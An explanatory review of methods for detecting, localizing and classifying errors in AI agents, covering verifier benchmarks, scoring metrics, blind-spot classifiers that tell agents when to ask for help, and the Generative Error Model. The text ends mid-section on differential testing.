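# Finding and diagnosing errors in AI agents that act over many steps

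## What it means to find an error in an agent that acts

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. It may be a program that plays a game, a robot, or a language model that can run commands and call software tools. Diagnosing an agent's errors means finding out whether it went wrong, where, and how. Good methods exist for models that give a single answer, such as a label for a photograph, but an agent may take hundreds of actions to reach a result, and each action changes the situation it faces next.

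Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and clear out old build files. At step 12 the agent deletes a folder of data that the tests need, mistaking it for build output. The command succeeds and prints nothing. The agent then reads files, edits code and fixes the bug. At step 60 it runs the tests, and they fail. Anyone who works backward from the failure will look first at the latest edits, which are harmless.

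A run is one attempt at a task, and a trace is the step-by-step written record of that run. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write that a step contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes, and what the environment returns. Datasets divide traces differently, so a "step" may be a single command in one dataset and a long message in another. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, the same kind of delay as in the deleted folder example.

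The delay arises because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes the agent as a loop. At time t, the agent receives an observation x(t), retrieves what seems relevant from its memory m(t), reasons, plans and picks an action u(t). A tool carries out the action and returns a result o(t). The agent then updates its memory, so m(t+1) depends on m(t), x(t), u(t) and o(t), and the loop starts again. The mistake at step 12 therefore enters both the agent's memory and the file system. Every later step may draw on both, so by step 60 the agent can be reasoning quite well from false information.

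Detection means determining whether a run went wrong. Here the failing tests show that it did, but with less thorough tests, nothing would have failed and the data would still be gone. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call a missed goal with no error or crash a silent failure. Localization means finding the step where the error occurred, which here is step 12, even though the symptom appears at step 60. Classification means identifying the kind of error. The agent might have misread the directory listing, never looked at it, or followed an ambiguous instruction, and each of these needs a different fix. The error at step 12 is also what researchers call a decisive error, meaning that correcting it would make the failed run succeed. Most traces also contain mistakes that aren't decisive, such as a mistyped search that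 the agent soon repeats correctly.

### Confident mistakes in classifiers

A classifier takes one input and returns one label, usually with a confidence score. Operators know to check labels with low confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies the mistakes a model makes with high confidence, which it calls unknown unknowns. In its example, a model learns from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in that training set, so the model may learn colour and little else, in which case it will confidently label a white dog a cat. The confidence score doesn't help find the white dogs, so someone has to look at pictures and supply the true labels, which costs money.

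Their method selects the pictures worth paying for, without access to the model's workings or its training data. It starts with all the inputs that the model has confidently put into one class (above a confidence of 0.65 in the experiments) and sorts them into groups. A standard pattern-mining algorithm proposes short descriptions made of feature values, and the method picks a set of them that covers every input. It favours groups that fit a brief description, differ from other groups, and have members with similar features and confidence. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, so the method uses a greedy procedure. At each step, it adds the description that covers the most new inputs relative to its penalty for falling short of these criteria. For N inputs, the total penalty is at most about ln N times the lowest possible.

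A bandit algorithm then decides which groups to spend the labelling budget on. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines that have paid well and machines barely tried. Each group is a machine, and pulling its lever means drawing a random input from the group and asking a person for the true label. The reward is 1 if the model made a confident mistake and 0 if its label was correct, minus a fraction of what the true label cost. After one pull per group, the algorithm always chooses the group with the highest sum of average reward and an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as labels from that group accumulate. Each labelled input leaves the pool, so a group can run out. The algorithm therefore multiplies an old reward by the fraction of the group that has remained since. If 50 pictures remained at the time and 25 remain now, the old reward counts half.

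With a budget of 20% of the inputs, the algorithm repeatedly sampled white chihuahuas and brown dogs, both missing from the training set, and sampled white cats less often. On the pictures, it came closer to an ideal strategy than random sampling, picking the inputs with the lowest confidence, or picking those least like the training data. The experiments somewhat favor the method, because in three of the four datasets the researchers created the gaps by removing whole subgroups from the training data. In the fourth, where models trained on reviews of electronics had to judge reviews of books, an existing bandit algorithm did slightly better with the same budget. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs mistakes that cluster and features that can describe the clusters. They point out that without such features, no algorithm will beat blind search.

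### The first wrong step in a written solution

A worked solution to a mathematics problem looks more like an agent's run, because its steps are ordered and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) is a test built on such solutions. A model reads a problem and a numbered solution and must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Only the earliest error counts because the steps after it are hard to judge. If step 3 gives x = 2 when the true value is 3, step 4 may apply flawless algebra to the wrong number, and people could reasonably disagree about whether step 4 is correct.

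The test has 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the first error, using reference solutions. Three of them had to agree, and the team consulted up to five before discarding a solution. They discarded about 30%, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Among the flawed solutions kept in the hardest subset, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time. The team did not ask annotators to name the type of error because it judged a clean set of categories unworkable.

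Of the grade-school solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step; in the hardest subset, 51.8% did. A good outcome is thus weak evidence of a good process, in mathematics and well beyond it. This undermines one popular way of training a verifier, a model built to mark steps as right or wrong. To avoid paying annotators, developers had labelled each step by how often a language model reached the right answer when continuing from it. Math-Shepherd, a well-known verifier trained this way, scored 31.5 on ProcessBench, while one that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5. Judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed to find the error, did better still. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9.

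The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must name the exact step that is wrong, and its accuracy on sound solutions, which it must pass. In the hardest subset, Llama-3.3-70B passed 90.5% of the sound solutions but found the error in only 28.2% of the flawed ones. Its harmonic mean is 43.0, whereas a plain average would be about 59. A model that approves everything scores zero because it finds no errors. Some verifiers give each step a number instead of a verdict, so they need a threshold to identify the error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error.

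ProcessBench is now partly outdated. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) still ranks o1-mini first, ahead of its own best verifier at 75.8, but the only proprietary judges in its comparison are the two models from 2024. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists a verifier called FlexiVe with scores between 80.4 and 90.1 on the four subsets, an average of about 86. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) exclude ProcessBench. They consider two of its subsets effectively saturated and suspect that models saw many of the problems in training.

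They turned to a harder successor, *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of recent olympiad problems with solutions by frontier models. These solutions are on average more than twice as long as those in ProcessBench's olympiad-level subsets. The main score is again a harmonic mean, here of the share of wrong steps caught and the share of right steps passed. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 reached 83.9 and Anthropic's opus-4.6 reached 73.7, though both models have since had successors. Marking steps is also the easier part of the task. In the original *Hard2Verify* results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 at judging whole solutions and 52.5 at identifying the error. So models are better at detecting that an error exists than at locating it, even when all the work is written out.

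### What the simple case takes for granted

Errors are easier to diagnose in classifiers and written solutions than in agents, partly because the examples are independent. Mislabelling a picture of a dog has no effect on the next picture, so the bandit algorithm can sample in any order. Steps within a solution do depend on one another, which ProcessBench handles by ignoring everything after the first error, but one solution still has no effect on the next. An agent's steps can't be separated this way, because whatever it did at step 12 is part of the problem it faces at step 13.

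Labeling the animal in a picture has one right answer, and so does identifying the earliest wrong step in a run. A coding agent, however, can fix the same bug in many acceptable ways. Huo and colleagues add that the same request may produce different runs, so a failure may not recur when someone tries to reproduce it, and a single reference run is a poor standard for judging the others.

An error is easier to recognize where it occurs in mathematics than in an agent's actions, because a reader can spot a false line of algebra without knowing what comes later, but must know what a folder held to judge whether deleting it was a mistake. Even in mathematics, though, seeing the later steps can help. Zhang and colleagues found that their verifier put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases when it could read only the steps so far. This fell to 15.7% when it could also read the later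 steps, largely because it stopped mistaking exploratory detours for errors.

An agent's errors can be hard to attribute because it shares its environment with users, other agents, and tools that can return incomplete or misleading output. Nothing else changes a photograph while a classifier labels it, but a colleague's script might have moved the test data into that folder at step 11, and it would then be unclear whose error it was.

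Different agents break different assumptions. A game-playing agent with a poor view of its world mainly breaks the assumption about visibility, while a team of language models mainly breaks the one about acting alone. A long software run can break all four.

### How to score a diagnosis

Suppose 20 of 100 runs failed, and a monitor flags 25 runs, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are justified, is 15/25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of failures it catches, is 15/20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 67%. (ProcessBench and *Hard2Verify* use the name F1 for harmonic means of other quantities, so their scores are not directly comparable with this one.) The monitor's accuracy is 85%, which is misleading because a monitor that never raises an alarm would get 80%. In *BioPRM* (2026), a study of verifiers for laboratory protocols, always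 answering "correct" gives a step accuracy of 88.53%.

Precision also depends on how common failures are. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail, the same monitor still catches 15 of them, but at the same false-alarm rate it also flags about 122 good runs, and precision drops to 11%. For this reason, Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such monitors to rank runs for human review.

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83. ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would face.

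The usual measure for localization is exact step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a method names the same step as the reference label. If a method is right in 3 of 10 failed runs and off by one step in 2 more, its exact step accuracy is 30% and its accuracy within one step is 50%. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, scored ProcessBench answers in this graded way, counting sound solutions as well as flawed ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b got 84.7% exactly right, 90.4% within one step, and 96.2% when it only had to detect whether a solution contained an error. Allowing for a one-step miss helps more in short texts, because a guess in the middle of a five-step solution is within one step of three of the five possible answers, while a guess in the middle of a 60-step run is within one step of only three of the 60.

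Some papers report first-error accuracy, which is similar to exact step accuracy. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) defines it to also give credit when a method reports no error in an error-free run. If half the runs are error-free, a method that never reports an error scores 50% on first-error accuracy and zero on exact step accuracy.

Either number is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random guessing is a poor one because labels are rarely spread evenly across steps. A random guess in a 50-step run is right 2% of the time, which makes 30% look impressive. On the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, however, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. This was mostly because when an agent gave up, the labels placed the error at the end of the run. On failures where a rerun could confirm the decisive step, the rule's accuracy was near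 chance. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's gain over the best rule of this kind.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two people, or two models, agree when they sort the same items into categories, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators sort 100 failures into planning errors and tool errors, and each labels 70 of them "planning", they would be expected to agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. That counts as moderate on conventional scales. Language models do not reliably do better. In *Formula-One Prompting* (2026), three models sorted 88 failed solutions to mathematics, physics and finance problems, and their pairwise kappas were 0.522, 0.385 and 0.306.

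## Game-playing agents that cannot see what matters

Even a simple agent may be unable to see what makes its action wrong. Many agents learn in a simulator by reinforcement learning. They try actions, collect rewards and gradually form a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Suppose a driving simulator contains no emergency vehicles. A car trained there cannot tell a real ambulance from any other large white vehicle, so it drives on when it should pull over. Its confidence gives no warning because it processes the ambulance as an ordinary vehicle, and more practice in the same simulator would not help.

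In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) call such states blind spots and treat finding them as a classification problem. They argue that the bandit search for a classifier's unknown unknowns is hard to apply here because an agent's states aren't independent examples with one right answer each.

Their definition of a blind spot compares the states an agent sees with the real ones behind them. Let s be a state as the agent sees it, and π(s) the action its policy picks there. Several real states r may look like s. An oracle, meaning a person or a better-equipped machine that sees the real state, supplies a function A(r, a), which is 0 if action a is acceptable in r and 1 if not. Then s is a blind spot if A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real state r that looks like s.

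Whether a state is a blind spot therefore depends on the policy. If the car always slowed down near large white vehicles, and that was acceptable for both vans and ambulances, the state would not be a blind spot, even though the car could not tell the two apart. The definition also ignores frequency, so a state can be a blind spot even if the car meets only one ambulance for every thousand vans.

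The agent can't remove a blind spot by adjusting its policy, because the van and the ambulance need different actions but appear to the agent as the same state, and the policy can give only one action per state. Ramakrishnan and colleagues left the policy unchanged and trained a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each state is a blind spot. The agent can ask for help when that probability is high.

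### Turning feedback into a classifier

The oracle labels real states, but the classifier has to judge states as the agent sees them. If the car passes ten white vans and no ambulance, the oracle approves of its driving ten times, even though the state is still a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise. Because of it, even many approvals can't rule out a blind spot, though one disapproval is enough to confirm it.

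Action mismatch noise arises when the oracle chooses its own action instead of judging the agent's, and the agent compares the two. If they differ, the agent may have made a mistake, or both actions may have been acceptable. This kind of feedback therefore produces false alarms in safe states.

The study compared five kinds of feedback:

- **Random-acceptable:** the oracle gives its verdict on the agent's action in randomly chosen states.
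- **Random-action mismatch:** the agent sees only what the oracle would do in randomly chosen states.
- **Demo-action mismatch:** the oracle plays the game, and the agent notes every difference from its own policy.
- **Demo-acceptable:** the oracle plays the game and afterwards rules on each difference.
- **Corrections:** the agent plays while the oracle watches and steps in whenever an action is unacceptable.

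Nobody would realistically label random states of the world, so the first two serve mainly as a comparison for the others.

Each visited state has a list of labels, such as 0, 0, 1, 0. The researchers combined these labels with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for estimating how reliable observers are when the right answers are unknown. The algorithm first takes the share of 1s in each list as the probability that the state is a blind spot. From these probabilities, it estimates the overall share of blind spots, called the prior, and how often safe states and blind spots each produce a 1. It then uses these estimates to recompute the probability for every state, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. For feedback without action mismatch noise, they fixed the rate of 1s from safe states at zero.

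Suppose that 20% of states are blind spots and that each visit to a blind spot has a 30% chance of exposing it. If five visits to a state all produce a 0, the probability that it is a blind spot is

0.2 × 0.7⁵ / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 0.04.

Five safe visits have cut the probability from 20% to about 4%. If each visit had only a 5% chance of exposing the blind spot, the same record would leave about 16%, so rare dangers take many more visits to rule out. A majority vote would do badly because even with a 30% chance of exposure per visit, most labels from a blind spot are 0s. Without action mismatch noise, a single 1 would make a blind spot certain. If noise caused safe states to produce a 1 on 10% of visits, a single 1 in five visits would raise the probability only from 20% to about 22%.

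These estimates cover only the states that the oracle labelled. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, extends them to the rest, giving more weight to the more certain estimates. Since blind spots are often rare, a classifier could be right most of the time by calling everything safe. The researchers therefore repeated the blind-spot examples in the training data until the two classes were balanced. Balancing makes blind spots look more common than they are, so they used a held-back 30% of the data to choose a threshold at which the share of predicted blind spots matched the estimated prior.

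### Two altered games

The researchers trained agents on two simple video games, then altered the games to stand in for the real world. In Catcher, a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to get under falling fruit. The agent sees three numbers: the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions. In the altered game, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, but the three numbers don't show which. The agent loses 100 points for being directly under bad fruit.

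In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and sees five numbers describing the bird and the pipes. It learns to fly high and swoop down through the gap. The altered game has copper pipes, which look the same to the agent as steel ones but carry a 100-point penalty for flying high.

The oracle was a program that had learned to play the altered game with the missing feature visible. A strict oracle accepted only the best action. A lenient oracle ranked all possible mistakes by how much future reward the agent would lose, and rejected only the worst 5% in Catcher and the worst 30% in FlappyBird.

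In Catcher, the classifier's F1 on states that the oracle had never labelled was as follows.

| Feedback | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random-acceptable | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random-action mismatch | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demo-acceptable | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demo-action mismatch | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

With random states and a strict oracle, the classifier is almost perfect, even when it learns only from mismatches. The algorithm can largely correct for the label noise if the sample is good. When the states come from someone playing the game, its F1 score falls by more than half.

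### Why data from acting mislead the classifier

A player's path doesn't cover every part of the game the way a random sample of states does, because each state follows from the one before and the player's choices determine where the path goes. In Catcher, a good demonstrator avoids bad fruit, so the demonstrations contain almost no states near bad fruit. The trained agent chases every fruit, so it will end up in those states.

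Corrections follow the agent's own path, but the oracle steps in before the agent reaches the most dangerous states. A strict oracle redirects the agent whenever it departs from the best action. The resulting path is much like a demonstration, and the three scores in the strict column are nearly equal. A lenient oracle lets the agent drift closer to the bad fruit before stepping in, and the classifier then learns more from corrections than from demonstrations.

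With a strict oracle, the classifier did only slightly better on states the oracle had labelled than on new ones. Its F1 for corrections was 0.478 on labelled states and 0.461 on new states, so difficulty generalizing can't be the main explanation. Dawid-Skene has to estimate the prior and the label rates from the same lopsided sample, and errors in those numbers affect its estimate for every state.

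Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, tested the effect of the missing states. They let the agent play the altered Catcher while the oracle recorded its verdicts without interrupting. The agent entered the dangerous states by mistake, which gave the classifier labels for them, and it later earned much more reward than an agent trained on ordinary corrections. This way of collecting data would be unacceptable with a real car.

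A safer alternative to letting the agent make mistakes is to use the corrections to estimate how one state leads to the next. The method then copies each "unacceptable" label to the states a few steps later, where the agent would probably have gone without the interruption. In Catcher, this worked about as well. It can also mislabel safe states as unacceptable, which makes the agent ask for help more often than it needs to.

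*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses the same gap for people supervising a simulated car. The software shows the supervisor where the car would be over the next ten steps, about one second, if it repeated its current action. When the supervisor takes over, the method assumes that their action would also be better than the car's in the next few predicted states. Extending this assumption over four steps worked best. A shorter horizon covered too few risky states, and a longer one included states that the correction no longer suited.

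After 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them driven by people, the car reached its destination in 76% of test drives. The best competing method reached 46% and needed people to drive for 4,900 steps. But Cai and colleagues were retraining the policy, which can't work for the agents the blind-spot classifier is meant for, because those agents don't see the difference between situations that need different actions.

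### How a poor classifier can still help

The classifier is meant to tell the agent when to ask an oracle for help, so it may be useful even with an F1 below 0.5. In the next test, the agent followed its own policy until the classifier flagged a state, then took the oracle's recommended action and continued. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported these results for FlappyBird, along with how often the agent asked.

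| Basis for asking | Reward, strict oracle | Queries | Reward, lenient oracle | Queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demo-acceptable | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demo-action mismatch | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |

With corrections from a lenient oracle, the agent asked 14% of the time and closed 58% of the gap in reward between never asking and always asking.

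With demo-acceptable feedback and a lenient oracle, the agent did worse than if it had never asked for help, even though the oracle had reviewed every mismatch and so made the labels more accurate than the raw mismatches. The review had correctly cleared the early states, where flying a little higher than the demonstrator was still acceptable. The agent therefore didn't ask for help there and ended up too high. The unreviewed mismatches were false alarms in those same states, which F1 counts as mistakes, but they made the agent ask early, and the oracle steered it away from the danger.

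In a 2020 article by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a classifier's F1 score and the reward earned by the agent using it moved in opposite directions. In the game Catcher, a classifier trained on 50,000 labels from an optimal demonstrator had an F1 of only 0.26 on unseen states, but the agent using it earned a reward of 44.9 and asked for help 29% of the time. When the demonstrator instead chose at random among the acceptable actions, F1 rose to 0.40 and the reward fell to −9.7.

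The second classifier was far better at ranking states by risk, with a ROC-AUC of 0.96 against 0.60, but its threshold was too high. Dawid-Skene had underestimated the share of blind spots, which threw off the calibration, and the agent asked only 15% of the time. Taking a third of the labels from optimal demonstrations to estimate the prior, and the rest from the more varied ones, recovered much of the reward. The threshold in this setup gave equal weight to a missed danger and an unnecessary question, so it should be lower where a crash is worse than a question.

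Neither study compared the classifier with an agent that asks equally often but at random. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 game and simulated-robot environments. Asking at random, with a tuned probability, beat more elaborate methods in several environments, and no method came first in more than three. So some of the gain in FlappyBird may come from asking at all, regardless of when. Timing probably matters there too, since with a lenient oracle, corrections led to a higher reward than raw mismatches did, and with fewer questions.

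To see what was achievable, Danesh and colleagues also trained hand-over policies directly under the test conditions, which a real developer could not do. These policies did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 of the 19, hand-over policies with access to the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal features and action probabilities. An agent that has only learned to act evidently doesn't represent its own uncertainty in an easily usable form.

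### Beyond a perfect oracle and three numbers

The experiments with Catcher and FlappyBird simplify the problem. The oracle was a program that answered at once. A human supervisor reacts late, so the agent may attach the correction to the wrong action. Each state also consists of only three or five numbers, so the agent returns to the same state often enough to collect several labels for it. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so the labels would first have to be pooled across similar images.

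The method also assumes that blind spots follow a pattern in what the agent observes. This is guaranteed in Catcher, because bad fruit falls only on the right and the agent observes the fruit's position. Without such a pattern, labels from visited states could not help predict blind spots in other states. If bad fruit fell everywhere, the classifier might be accurate, but the agent would have to ask for help almost constantly.

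*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption of a perfect oracle. Its helper stands in for a human and has blind spots of its own, though in the experiments it was again a trained program. In the driving task, the agent had never encountered an ambulance, and the helper drove badly near trucks. The agent could perceive ambulances this time, but it had learned to ignore features that made no difference in the simulator.

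The method first identifies which of those ignored features improve a prediction of the helper's actions. When the agent and the helper disagree in a demonstration, it attributes the disagreement to the agent if an ignored feature is present, such as a nearby ambulance, and otherwise to a random mistake by the helper. A later method, the Generative Error Model, addresses this distinction more directly. In the simulator, where the agent's policy is optimal, the method counts a predicted helper action as the helper's error if it would lose a lot of reward. It then trains one classifier for the agent and one for the helper, and whichever of the two is less likely to be in a blind spot takes control.

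This came close to the reward of a hand-over policy trained with full access to the real environment. The search for ignored features was essential. The simulator had green trees and the demonstrations had red ones. When the researchers skipped the search, the classifier treated red trees as a sign of danger and the helper drove all the time. The method does not cover states where both the agent and the helper have blind spots. It also needs a visible clue. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that if the agent's sensors pick up only 30% of ambulances, the agent can learn to hand over control only for those.

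Later work has used real people as the helper. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used data from 134 simulated missions to train a robot that explores tunnel-like spaces. The robot learned to predict how far it would get alone and how much a human's intervention would help, which matters because a novice's directions may achieve nothing. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, the policy explored more efficiently, raised fewer unnecessary alerts, and supported novices better without hindering experts.

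Sun, Li and Tian (2026), in *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, gave the classifier more input. Their agent is π0.5, a large model that controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions, and its helper is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A small classifier takes in 3,116 numbers, most of them from π0.5's internal features, and estimates how much the arm needs help. To make labels without a human oracle, the researchers restored a saved state, let π0.5 continue from it several times, and used the share of failures as the label. Labels of this kind produced weak verifiers in mathematics, where the verifier must judge whether each step is right, but they suit a robot arm better because the classifier only has to predict whether the arm will finish the task.

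On 200 simulated episodes, the success rate rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, but this difference of four episodes could easily be chance. All 139 episodes without a call for help succeeded, so the classifier missed very little, but it raised many false alarms. Astra handed control straight back in 48 of the 61 episodes with a call. When Sun and colleagues restarted π0.5 alone from the states where it had first called, it succeeded 78% of the time.

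The restarts may not be a fully reliable standard, though. On one task, π0.5 succeeded in only 3 of 25 restarts, but all five original episodes had succeeded without any corrective action from Astra.

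## Telling a blind spot from a slip and from an impossible task

When a car fails to pull over for an ambulance, it may have been unable to tell the ambulance from a van, or it may have recognized the ambulance and then steered badly. The blind-spot classifier doesn't separate these causes, even though a better sensor would help with the first and more practice with the second. Neither would help if the road had no room to pull over.

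*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Generative Error Model to tell blind spots from slips. An observer who knows the task well watches an actor (a program, robot or person) and infers from its actions what the actor can't see and how often it slips.

### How the model explains an action

The true state is a list of features, such as an object's position and colour. A hidden mask b has one entry per feature, which is 1 if the actor can't observe that feature and 0 if it can. The observation o is the true state without the masked features.

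The model then fills the gaps with whatever the actor seems to assume, which gives the implied state s. For example, a colour-blind agent might treat every object as green. The actor takes the best action for the implied state with probability 1 − η and a random action with probability η. The execution noise η ranges from 1% to 40% and covers every error that the mask doesn't explain, including carelessness, slow reactions and poor training.

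Given a record D of states and actions, Bayes' rule yields the probability of each combination of mask and noise:

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) P(η) ∏ᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) π\*(aᵢ | s, η)

P(b) and P(η) are the prior probabilities, and π\* is the probability of the recorded action aᵢ under the rule above. The sum is over every implied state that fits the observation, and the product is over every recorded action.

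With three features there are eight masks, so a computer can evaluate the formula for all of them. For larger problems, the researchers used collapsed Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws a mask given the current noise rate, then a noise rate given that mask. The share of draws in which a combination appears estimates its probability. "Collapsed" means the procedure sums over the observations and implied states instead of drawing them too. The observations and states depend so closely on the mask that drawing each in turn would leave the sampler almost stuck on one mask.

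### Ten moves toward a red object

Suppose an agent has four possible actions and should collect green objects and avoid red ones. The observer sees it move toward a red object ten times out of ten.

If the agent is colour-blind and assumes everything is green, its best action is to move toward the object. If 10% of its actions are random, it makes that move with probability 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, because a random choice also picks it a quarter of the time. The probability of ten such moves in a row is 0.925¹⁰, or about 0.46.

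If the agent sees colour perfectly, it approaches a red object only by accident. Even with 40% noise, the probability is 0.4/4 = 0.1 per move and 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, for all ten moves. The record is therefore about 4.6 billion times more likely if the agent is colour-blind. Even an observer who had given colour-blindness a one-in-a-million chance would now favour it by about 4,600 to 1.

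A single move toward red would have favoured colour-blindness by only about 9 to 1, so the evidence is strong only because the agent moved toward red repeatedly. Moves toward green objects are not evidence either way, because an agent that sees colour makes them too.

### A colour-blind program and a confusing kitchen

The first experiment used much the same situation. A trained agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid containing one red or green object. It could observe its horizontal and vertical distance from the object but not the colour, and 10% of its actions were random. After 100 data points, the model gave the correct mask a 70% probability. It also estimated that the agent's actions fitted the assumption "green" about 80% of the time.

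The model estimated the noise poorly, with 40% as the most likely value. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that a higher rate can account for more of the actions in the data. This explanation seems incomplete, because in the worked example, raising the colour-blind agent's noise from 10% to 40% lowers the probability of the record from 0.46 to 0.03. The trained agent may also have departed from the observer's best policy non-randomly, for example by taking the other of two equally short routes, and the model can only count such departures as noise.

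Still, a poor estimate of the noise was better than none. When the researchers fixed the noise rate at 1% and tested an agent with 30% noise, the model inferred additional blind spots because it could not otherwise account for the random actions.

In the second experiment, human participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen, with a one-minute refresher after every five. The kitchen had 14 ingredients in 14 places, and nothing distinguished the salt from the sugar. Adding a wrong ingredient or serving an incomplete dish counted as an error. About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors. Salt and sugar mix-ups made up 7.23% of all actions, and other mistakes made up 16.78%.

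For each participant, the model had to name exactly the two places whose contents the person couldn't identify. The researchers allowed up to three hidden places, which makes 470 possible sets of hidden places, so a random guess would be right 0.2% of the time. The model was right about 30% of the time. It did far better than a version with the noise rate fixed at 1%, and almost as well as one given a roughly correct noise rate of 20%.

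The model still got the mask wrong for most participants, although the reference answer may be wrong in some of these cases. The researchers assigned everyone the same true mask, so if a participant had worked out which container held the salt, a correct answer from the model would count as wrong. Across participants, the model did identify sugar as the ingredient people most probably believed was in the salt's place.

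### When the record fits both explanations

Blindness and noise are easy to separate in the worked example because the agent makes the same mistake every time. Suppose instead that it meets ten red objects, approaches two and correctly moves away from the other eight. An agent with full sight and 40% noise moves away with probability 0.7 and approaches with probability 0.1, so the probability of this record is 0.7⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0006.

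A colour-blind agent with 10% noise guesses each time whether the object is green or red, with equal probability. It approaches with probability 0.925 when it guesses green and 0.025 when it guesses red, which averages 0.475. It moves away with the same average probability, so the probability of a given sequence of ten moves is 0.475¹⁰, also about 0.0006. The record therefore can't show whether an agent needs a sensor or training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such problems ill-posed and recommend strong priors, so the answer depends on what the observer believed beforehand.

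Some errors are neither blind spots nor random noise. A cook who misremembers a recipe, for example, will get the same dish wrong every time, which can look like a blind spot. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) divides errors more finely, into mistaken goals, mistakes from limited planning, and slips in execution, such as dropping a block. With more categories, an observer can describe errors better but has more explanations to tell apart.

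The Generative Error Model requires the observer to know the true state, including the features hidden from the actor, and the best policy for that state. The record also labels each action as an error or not, but the formula omits these labels because they follow from the true state, the action and the observer's standard of what is acceptable. These requirements are realistic for someone supervising an autopilot in a simulator, who can see everything. But the model can't find a blind spot that the observer shares. It also needs labels for individual actions, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave errors that show only at the end of a sequence to later work.

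### When no agent could have succeeded

The model assumes that a good action was available. If a warehouse robot never delivers its packages, its policy may be bad, or a pallet may be blocking every route. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) calls the first an agent error and the second an environment error. The paper's tool, AIProbe, distinguishes them by giving the same task to the agent and an independent planner.

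AIProbe first generates varied environments and tasks by Latin hypercube sampling. In a grid with lava, for example, the side length may range from 3 to 50. To draw 100 samples, AIProbe divides that range into 100 equal intervals and draws one value from each. It does the same for the number of lava tiles, so the tests cover every part of both ranges. For each environment, it then samples the positions of the lava, the agent's start, and its goal.

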